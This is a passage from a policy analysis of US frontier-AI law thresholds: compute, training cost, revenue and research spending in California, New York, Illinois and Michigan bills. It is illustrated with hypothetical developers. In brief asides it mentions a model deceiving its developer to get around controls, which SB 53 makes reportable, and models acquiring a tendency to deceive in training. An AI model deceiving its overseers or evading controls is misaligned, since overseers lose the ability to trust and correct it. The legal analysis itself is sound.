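Members of Congress have since begun treating distillation as theft. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act, which targets Chinese companies that distil American models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a House committee advanced another bill on distillation in April 2026. Such bills aim to stop or punish the copying, while the RAISE rule would have put safety duties on whoever made the copy. Both approaches depend on showing which model was the source.

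### Spending without a compute threshold

Michigan's HB 4668, which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced twelve days after the RAISE Act passed, has no compute threshold at all. Under the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), a large developer is one that has developed:

- a foundation model whose computing power cost at least $5 million; and
- within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models whose computing power cost at least $100 million in total.

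A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Like a compute threshold, this definition excludes a bank's fraud-detection system, but it also excludes a specialised biology model.

Michigan's total includes models that would each cost too little to count in New York. The firm with three $40 million runs is therefore a large developer in Michigan if it developed all three within a year. The $5 million condition excludes hardly anyone, because a developer whose models all cost less than that would need more than 20 of them in 12 months to reach $100 million.

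| Firm's models | Counted total in New York | Large developer in New York, June 2025 text | Large developer in Michigan, if all within 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three trained from scratch at $40 million each | $0 | No | Yes |
| Three distilled from frontier models at $40 million each | $120 million | Yes | Yes |
| One distilled from a frontier model at $8 million | $8 million | No | No |
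| Thirteen distilled from frontier models at $8 million each | $104 million | Yes | Yes |
| One trained from scratch at $200 million, with over 10^26 operations | $200 million | Yes | Yes |

Michigan's 12-month limit lets a developer leave the covered group. A company that finished a $150 million model and then developed nothing for a year would no longer be a large developer in Michigan, even if millions of people still used the model, but it would have remained one in New York.

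Michigan's bill also values computing power at the price when the developer used it, while the RAISE Act used the price at the start of training. If rental prices rise during a long run, as they did in 2026, a run expected to cost less than $100 million at starting prices could end up above that threshold. Michigan's method better reflects what the computing was worth, but makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the bill will apply. The bill also doesn't limit the count to the final run, so developers could dispute whether failed runs count.

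Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) grouped the bill with New York's as similar legislation. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, lists a favourable committee report on 11 September 2025 and another referral a week later.

Illinois's SB 3444 defines a frontier model as one trained with either more than 10^26 operations or a compute cost above $100 million, whereas SB 1047 required both. If SB 3444 also measures cost at market prices, a model could qualify with roughly half of 10^26 operations at the October 2026 transaction price.

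Under the Illinois bill, a developer that meets this wider definition is not liable for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it publishes a safety protocol and meets the bill's other conditions. The definition is therefore less strict than it looks, because widening it lets more developers claim this protection. A developer with costs near $100 million would have a reason to estimate them on the high side.

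### Why New York dropped both

Hochul opened negotiations with a replacement copied almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but a test of $500 million in yearly revenue replaced the cost test.

In her approval message, Governor Hochul criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). Before the signing, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups had also urged changes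 that would bring the bill closer to California's SB 53. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

The complaint about specificity fits the distillation rule, which left its central comparison undefined. It applies less well to the cost test, which had a fairly detailed definition and which nearly every model above 10^26 operations would have met anyway. Uniformity with SB 53 explains both removals better, because Hochul had started from that law's text, which had neither provision.

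City & State gives the case for keeping the test based on compute spending. Many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital but have little or no revenue, and companies in countries such as China generally have lower revenue. The test would have covered these companies if they trained large enough models.

The amended law contains neither the $100 million cost test nor the distillation rule, although one National Law Review summary described it as keeping both alongside the revenue test. It now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A small model distilled from scratch with 4 × 10^24 operations is far below that threshold, whether a start-up or Google makes it.

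## California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it: $500 million in revenue

Senator Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a much narrower bill than the one Newsom had vetoed. It requires developers to publish certain information about their models and report serious incidents. Developers that are large enough must also explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe. The bill doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or require a way to shut one down. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

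SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers have duties, and company revenue to decide which of them have heavier ones. It has no test of training cost.

### Two tiers

The definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, create two groups:

- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

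The operations include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so an update can take a company over the compute threshold. SB 1047 had left open whether later work counted. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for its first version and adds 1.2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning for each of three later versions, each built on the one before. The third update brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, and the company becomes a frontier developer without a single training run of that size. The list doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs, so developers can still dispute whether those count.

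The definition also depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. A hospital group that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on medical records is therefore not a frontier developer, even though the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

The table lists the main duties in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

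| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts only | Basic facts, plus summaries of the risk assessments, their results and any part outside evaluators played |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
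| Tell a suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Avoid materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and about following its own safety framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
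| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic report covers seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers, so a developer below the revenue threshold could complete the report without disclosing whether it had tested the model.

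Incident reports are more useful, but most reportable incidents have already caused harm. They include death or injury resulting from theft of a model or loss of control over it. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A small developer must report this even if nobody has been harmed.

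The civil penalty in the last row of the table applies only to large frontier developers, which weakens all the duties in the middle column. For example, a small frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk this fine.

### From no revenue test to $500 million

In early July 2025 the bill had a single tier and no revenue test. Anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and was subject to all the bill's duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 16 July, records that Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million.

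Committee staff took the figure from Anthropic's proposal *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published nine days earlier. Anthropic suggested two possible cutoffs for transparency rules: annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual research and development or capital spending of about $1 billion. The company described them as examples it had discussed internally and invited start-ups to comment. California adopted the revenue figure without the spending alternative, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year but had almost no revenue would have fallen outside the bill.

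Staff gave two reasons for the change. It was meant to spare smaller start-ups, and it drew on the work of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had convened after his veto. The group had concluded in its June 2025 report, as Heim and Koessler did, that a compute threshold worked best as a first filter.

The second reason doesn't support a revenue test very well. A first filter needs a second step that looks at risk, and revenue doesn't show what a model can do. The Working Group had advised against such tests. In a passage that the September analysis quotes, it called generic developer-based thresholds "generally undesirable" because small organisations can build influential and possibly dangerous models, and it gave DeepSeek as an example. It also warned that these thresholds could catch big companies from other industries that were only experimenting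 with AI.

In September, three trade associations, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, used that passage to argue that the bill should focus on the model's risk, not the developer's size. They represent many of the large companies in the covered group, which have an obvious interest in seeing smaller competitors regulated too. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the Working Group had made it first. But the associations overstated the exclusion in their letter, where they described the bill as applying to models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. By then the bill also placed the basic duties on every other developer above the compute threshold.

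After opponents had asked for a narrower bill, the amendments of 5 September added that lower tier and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Their effect on a developer depended on its revenue. The table shows what each version would have required of a company with a model above 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Early July 2025 | With the July committee amendments | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
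| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

Compared with the July amendments, the final text was stricter for developers with less than $100 million in revenue and more lenient for those with between $100 million and $500 million. Legislators also eased the rules for the largest companies by dropping a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

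Anthropic supported the September version. In its letter to the committee, it praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered "less likely to develop powerful models". That is true of small companies in general, but the revenue test only matters for companies that have already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Among those companies, low revenue is weak evidence of how powerful the model is. Anthropic also mentioned that small companies find compliance harder to pay for, which is the better defence of the exemption.

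### Who can change the figure

The July bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation every year from January 2027. The new definition could have used a model's abilities or the developer's finances as well as compute. The Attorney General would have had to consider thresholds in other laws and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. The Attorney General would also have had to consider whether a developer could know before training that the law covered it, how simple the calculation was, and whether outsiders could check it.

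Only the Legislature, however, could extend coverage to less wealthy developers or ones well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that such developers could create a substantial risk of catastrophe, the remedy was to send the Legislature a report with a proposal.

Amendments in September replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly report from the California Department of Technology, which normally approves and oversees the state government's IT projects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The department advises legislators on whether the definitions of a frontier model and of the two tiers need changing, and it may propose criteria based on capability. It can't change the definitions itself, and any change to the $500 million threshold requires a new law.

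The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. On the same date, the Office of Emergency Services starts yearly reports on safety incidents, and the Attorney General starts yearly reports on whistleblowers. The department will therefore make its first recommendations before California has published a full set of data on how the law has worked.

A fixed definition gives companies certainty and prevents a single official from greatly enlarging the covered group, but it is slower to change. Because AI changes quickly, the Working Group had recommended a way to update the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measures altogether. A recommendation that legislators can ignore is a weaker way to do this.

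SB 53 also doesn't adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million threshold. If prices rose by 3% a year, $500 million in 2036 would buy what about $372 million buys in 2026, so the law would cover slightly smaller companies. This effect is minor for AI developers, whose sales can double within a year.

### What counts as revenue

The definition covers all gross revenue, including revenue from outside AI or outside California. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a laboratory that raises $5 billion and has no customers counts as having no revenue.

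A developer's total revenue includes the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, are under its control, or share a controlling owner with it. This stops a large technology company from avoiding the threshold by moving its model training into a subsidiary that sells nothing. If a cloud company owns 30% of a laboratory but doesn't control it, the cloud company's revenue isn't counted, however much it has invested. The definitions don't specify what "control" means, which could matter for an investor with a small stake but special voting rights.

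Two hypothetical laboratories each have 60 employees and $30 million in sales. Each trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $380 million at the October 2026 transaction price if the H100s run at 40% of their peak speed. One laboratory is independent and funded by venture capital, while the other belongs to a retailer with $40 billion in yearly sales.

The retailer's laboratory becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training. It has to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments with each release, and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. The independent laboratory publishes the seven basic facts. If the two models are equally capable, the public learns much more about the retailer's model only because grocery sales put its developer over the revenue threshold.

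The different treatment makes some sense as a rule about ability to pay, because the retailer has lawyers and a compliance department that its laboratory can use. But an independent laboratory that can spend $380 million on one training run can presumably afford to write a safety framework too.

The Working Group's warning about companies from other industries has less force here, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on its own frontier model is doing more than experimenting. The compute test excludes a retailer that only buys access to someone else's model, whatever its revenue. It also excludes companies that only host models or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York's version of the law.

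One alternative is to count only revenue from AI. A June 2026 framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers with more than $500 million in "AI-derived revenue", adjusted for inflation, or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The retailer's grocery sales would not count. But many companies build AI into products that also earn money for other reasons, such as office software or a search engine funded by advertising, so someone would have to decide how much of each sale came from AI. Total revenue, by contrast, appears in a company's accounts, and outsiders can check it if the company is listed and publishes them. They can't easily check the revenue of an independent laboratory that keeps its accounts private, and it is for these laboratories that whether a developer meets the threshold is most often in doubt.

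Even total revenue can be disputed, because SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues". Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's models through a cloud company's online store, and the cloud company keeps 20%. The laboratory records $600 million, which is above the $500 million threshold, if accounting rules treat it as the seller, but only $480 million if they treat the cloud company as the seller.

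The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in February doesn't become a large frontier developer until the following January, about ten months later. For a fast-growing company, the delay can be longer if it is measured from when monthly revenue reached an annual rate of $500 million. A developer that earns $10 million in January 2027 and grows by 20% a month would earn about $43 million in September, equivalent to more than $500 million a year, and $74 million in December, equivalent to about $890 million a year. But its total for 2027 would be only $396 million, so it would stay in the lower tier throughout 2028. It would become a large frontier developer in January 2029, more than 15 months after its revenue reached an annual rate of $500 million, and it may release several new models in that time.

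The same rule delays a company's exit. A developer that earned $700 million last year and is on course for $200 million this year keeps all its duties until January.

It is harder to tell when an acquired laboratory becomes large, because the law doesn't specify when two companies must be affiliates for their revenues to be combined. If the retailer buys the independent laboratory in June, the laboratory may become large that day, because its new owner had enough revenue in the preceding year. But if the law counts only companies that were already affiliates during the preceding year, the laboratory doesn't become large until January.

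### The incentive to stay below the threshold

A common objection to sharp thresholds is that they reward developers for staying just below them. A developer with revenue of $499 million must produce the basic report and faces no civil penalty. With another $2 million in sales, everything in the right-hand column of the table applies to it. To stay below the threshold, it might postpone a contract from December to January, or sell through a partner to record less revenue. Splitting the business into several companies wouldn't work if the same owner controlled them all.

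The usual reply is that the extra duties cost very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. Suppose they require ten full-time employees at $400,000 each, including overheads. This is a guess, and probably a high one, since the law mostly requires documents. The total is $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue at the threshold. If the developer makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would lose $4 million in profit by turning away $8 million in sales. Staying below the threshold would therefore pay only if the developer otherwise expected revenue between $500 million and $508 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would rarely land in that range, and would be far above it a year later.

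The range grows with the assumed cost of the extra duties. If they cost $20 million, it would extend to $540 million, which is still narrow for a growing company.

Some evidence suggests that the real cost of compliance is low, at least for the largest laboratories. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and it mentioned similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little to add. The evidence is weaker for a laboratory about to cross the threshold for the first time, which may have to set up a safety team and internal procedures that the established companies have had for years.

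The money may also be the smaller part of the burden. A large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes, and can be fined if it doesn't. If the framework promises a set of tests before each release, skipping them to match a competitor's launch becomes a legal violation. A developer might value the freedom to skip them at much more than $4 million. The trade associations worried about the fines themselves. They called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue.

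SB 53's lower tier makes the jump in duties smaller than it would have been under the July amendments, which imposed all the duties at $100 million and none below it. The jump would be smaller still if the basic report included even a short statement about safety testing.

### New York and Illinois adopt the same threshold

New York's amended RAISE Act, which replaced the original's spending test and distillation rule, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the Act's revenue threshold as identical to California's. Cooley notes that the threshold also counts affiliates' revenue. Some shorter summaries of the law leave affiliates out, and anyone who relied on one would put the retailer's laboratory in the wrong tier.

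The Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and the deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also write and publish a safety framework. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original Act. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

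Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's definitions, including the threshold of $500 million in revenue, counted together with affiliates over the preceding calendar year, but it defines a frontier developer differently. California's definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used, as does New York's, which appears in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The hospital group that fine-tunes an open-weight model is probably still exempt in Illinois, but it would have a harder time proving it, because the operations in the original training run count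 toward the model's total.

Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, frontier developers of any size must report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish the seven basic facts with each release. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which may help officials judge who controls the company and so whose revenue counts.

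The large developers' main duties begin on 1 January 2028. They must publish and follow a safety framework, as in California, and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

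| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for the upper tier | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |

The gap between the tiers is wider in Illinois than in California, so developers there have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold. A developer below it avoids the framework, the audit, the disclosure statement and the fee. In an earlier print of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly set the fee at each large developer's "pro rata share" of the state's cost of administering the law. If that cost were $3 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would pay $600,000. A sixth company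 would reduce the share to $500,000, so each company that stayed below the threshold would raise the others' fees. The same print applied the main civil penalties only to large frontier developers, as California does. The maximum penalties in that print were $1 million and then $3 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws now form, in effect, a national standard because developers offer their models everywhere. Since the revenue threshold is the same in each state, a developer can work out its tier once for all three. In practice it will follow the strictest version of each duty, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, paying for an audit.

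The shared figure also makes the threshold harder to raise than to lower. If California's Department of Technology recommended $1 billion and the Legislature agreed, a developer with $700 million in revenue would still need a safety framework in New York and an audit in Illinois. It would be free of all such duties only if all three states raised the figure. If California instead lowered its threshold to $250 million, a developer with $300 million would immediately have to publish a framework that anyone in the country could read.

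## The proposal to use research spending instead of compute

Anthropic suggested a spending test in the same proposal from which California took its revenue test, published on 7 July 2025. That day, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) published a much longer argument for using spending, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They proposed that laws on frontier AI should apply to companies based on what they spend on AI research, whatever models they have trained. Dean Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

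Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The term means work to train models on broad data so that they can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human, or better. The wording has no compute threshold.

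Ball and Ramakrishnan call this language "simply illustrative". A legislature could change the dollar figure, count only spending on compute, or join several tests with "and" or "or". It could also regulate the whole company if it has trained a certain kind of model, for instance one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe that design as a sensible intermediate step.

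Their argument rests on three claims:

- Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.
- Some important risks come from how a company operates, and no single model's properties reveal them.
- The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

They conclude that whether the law applies should depend on the company. They would also put less weight on regulating particular uses, the approach Newsom suggested in his veto message, though they accept that some such rules may be warranted. In their view, users can do little to detect or fix a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and rules on use can burden far more businesses than rules on a few developers.

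### Training compute and o1-mini

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a far smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), though they warn the figure could be wrong.

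A small model of that period with 100 billion parameters very probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so the model would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, which is implausibly many.

Models like o1 also do better when they have more time to work through a question, so their ability depends partly on inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes and finds that all of them use training compute as the trigger and none imposes a duty based on inference.

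Reinforcement learning has also made training compute harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that the stages after the main training run take 10% to 20% of training compute, up from about 1%. They also raise two questions for future laws. If a model keeps learning after release, everyday use might count as training. And if a developer's covered model produces a design that needs less training compute, a new model with that design might fall below the threshold even though its abilities came from the covered one. States could answer such questions differently, so a model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

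Other researchers see the same trend. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs when progress came from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining as its example of how a proxy can fail.

However, a compute threshold can miss a model such as o1-mini and still cover its developer. Under SB 53, a company with enough revenue and one model above 10^26 operations must have a safety framework, although it needn't publish a release report for a model below the threshold. The o1-mini example would fully undermine this design only if OpenAI had no model above 10^26. That was possible in 2024, since nobody outside the company knew whether even the full o1 had crossed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models to pass the usual thresholds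 within a few years, and their greater worry was that the thresholds would then cover too many developers.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball had given a simpler reason for distrusting compute, which is that developers will try to get the same results with less of it because it costs money, even if no law gives them a reason to. The same objection applies to research spending, which is also a cost. A leading company may put its savings into more research, which would keep its total spending high, but a newcomer that copies the cheaper method can stay below both thresholds.

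### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers have little to do with a model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that fails to protect a powerful algorithm, which a foreign adversary steals and uses to build its own models. In another example, a company doesn't vet its staff properly and an insider sabotages its safety systems. A third company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk depends on the people and other systems involved as well as the model.

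Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, one model might be a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model has some. A regulator that examined each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

The paper compares AI developers with banks and drug manufacturers. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it riskier, so American law mostly regulates individual drugs. A bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on defences against new attacks.

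All this is a good reason to impose duties on the company, but it doesn't settle how a law should choose which companies to cover. SB 53 selects large developers by compute and revenue and still requires them to report on risks from internal use. A legislature could add requirements for staff vetting or protection of algorithms without changing either threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a model-based trigger can be combined with duties on the whole company, though they think this approach keeps some of the drawbacks of measuring models.

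A spending test is better than a compute threshold at covering a company whose most dangerous possession is an algorithm. Such a company might spend $1.5 billion a year on new training methods and test them only on small models. A compute threshold would not cover it, although it would have secrets worth stealing before it trained a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations.

The comparison with banks supports a spending threshold less well. A bank's size is part of the danger because the failure of a large bank damages more people and businesses, but a research budget isn't dangerous in this way. If the worry is that hundreds of millions of people depend on one AI system, the number of users measures that dependence more directly than research spending does.

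### How quickly companies change

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the companies at the frontier, and their spending, to change much more slowly than models. A threshold for companies would therefore need fewer updates, and legislators without technical training could follow the changes more easily. They estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier.

The leading companies have since grown very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. These figures are for sales, not research spending, so they test the claim only indirectly, but they make it hard to assume that a company's finances are stable.

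The claim is more plausible if it is about which companies lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were both at the frontier in 2025 and already exceeded the $1 billion threshold, so their growth since then is no reason to change it. But if every developer's research budget tripled each year, a smaller firm that spent $120 million would pass $1 billion within two years without getting any closer to the leaders. Legislators would then have to raise the threshold or accept that it covers more companies.

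Between July 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic raised its suggested revenue threshold from about $100 million to $500 million but kept its suggested spending threshold at $1 billion. This is weak evidence that spending thresholds last longer, because California had adopted a $500 million revenue threshold in the meantime and Anthropic may have matched it. A threshold that hasn't changed may also no longer work. The 10^26 compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order is still used in the state laws of 2026, although the models it selects have changed a great deal.

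### The California report's different answer

Three weeks before the spending proposals, the Working Group that Newsom had convened reached a different conclusion in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report distinguishes four kinds of threshold and gives an example of each from another area of law.

| Kind of threshold | What it could measure in AI | Example from another area |
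| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Partial exemption from injury records for businesses with at most 10 employees |
| Cost-level | Compute used to build a model | Air-pollution permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
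| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

They first match the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse could use tests of dangerous abilities. They then ask how early the figure is available, how easily someone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. For example, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can count a model's users only after release.

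Critics of SB 53 later quoted the report's warning against generic developer-level thresholds. That warning was about small developers and companies from other industries. The report adds that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount.

A test based on AI research spending largely avoids the problem of companies from other industries, because a supermarket's grocery sales don't count toward it. Bommasani and colleagues warned against "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works, and AI research spending isn't one of those. But their point about small developers still applies, because a company that builds a dangerous model on a $300 million research budget would fall well below the $1 billion threshold.

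Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They maintain that the largest companies would still pose distinctive risks, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they don't have a very good answer for the other developers.

Bommasani and colleagues considered training compute possibly the most attractive measure of the resources used to develop a model, because monetary cost and dataset size are hard to compare across developers. They still advised against using it alone. Models that produce text, images or video need very different amounts of compute, and better methods quickly make a threshold outdated. Compute also doesn't indicate how many people will use a model. Their list of recent complications (inference, distillation and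 synthetic data) closely resembles the list in the spending proposal.

The disagreement is mainly about what should supplement or replace compute. Bommasani and colleagues see promise in tests of dangerous abilities and measures of actual impact, but they say that there is no agreement yet on which tests to trust and that developers of open-weight models may not know who uses their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a law triggered by the discovery of a dangerous ability would reward developers for not looking. A spending threshold doesn't create that incentive, because a company can't gain an exemption by not testing its models.

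Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation. Reducing that burden is also one of the main aims of the $1 billion spending test.

### A laboratory with no sales

A laboratory might spend $2 billion of its investors' money on AI research each year and have nothing to sell. It would fall below California's revenue threshold, but its research spending would be twice the proposed $1 billion threshold.

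Research spending shows how much effort a company is putting into its next models, whereas revenue comes from what customers have already bought. The sample wording also counts planned spending, so a company that budgets $2 billion for 2027 is covered on the basis of that plan, while under SB 53 it would be covered only after a full year of accounts. However, plans are internal and can change. A developer that plans to spend $990 million and ends up spending $1.1 billion would not be covered until the following January, unless it revised its plan during the year.

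Anthropic's 2025 proposal could have covered the laboratory too, but its wording left some doubt. As an alternative to revenue, the announcement gave a figure of about $1 billion a year in either research spending or capital spending, which includes the purchase of chips and data centres. The accompanying *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* contains no figures. It defines frontier models by a combination of compute, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and it exempts small companies by "either an annual revenue or aggregate R&D expenditure threshold". The laboratory, which had no sales, would be exempt if low revenue alone were enough, but not if a company had to be small on both measures.

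Anthropic's later framework, released in June 2026, covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and passes either the revenue threshold or the spending threshold. Capital spending no longer counts toward the spending threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says this would cover a small number of companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, also contains a spending test.

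The table applies three of these definitions to hypothetical developers whose finances stay the same from year to year.

| Developer | Largest model, in operations | AI research spending | Revenue | Large developer under SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory with no sales | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Established seller of AI | 3 × 10^26 | $700 million | $800 million, all from AI | Yes | No | Yes |
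| Retailer's laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $600 million | $40 billion, with $30 million from AI | Yes | No | No |
| Laboratory that tests new methods on small models | 5 × 10^24 | $1.5 billion | None | No | Yes | No |

A spending test alone leaves out the established seller, even though it has more customers and a larger model than the laboratory with no sales. This is a reason to let developers qualify through either spending or revenue, rather than replace the revenue test with a spending test.

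### What counts as AI research

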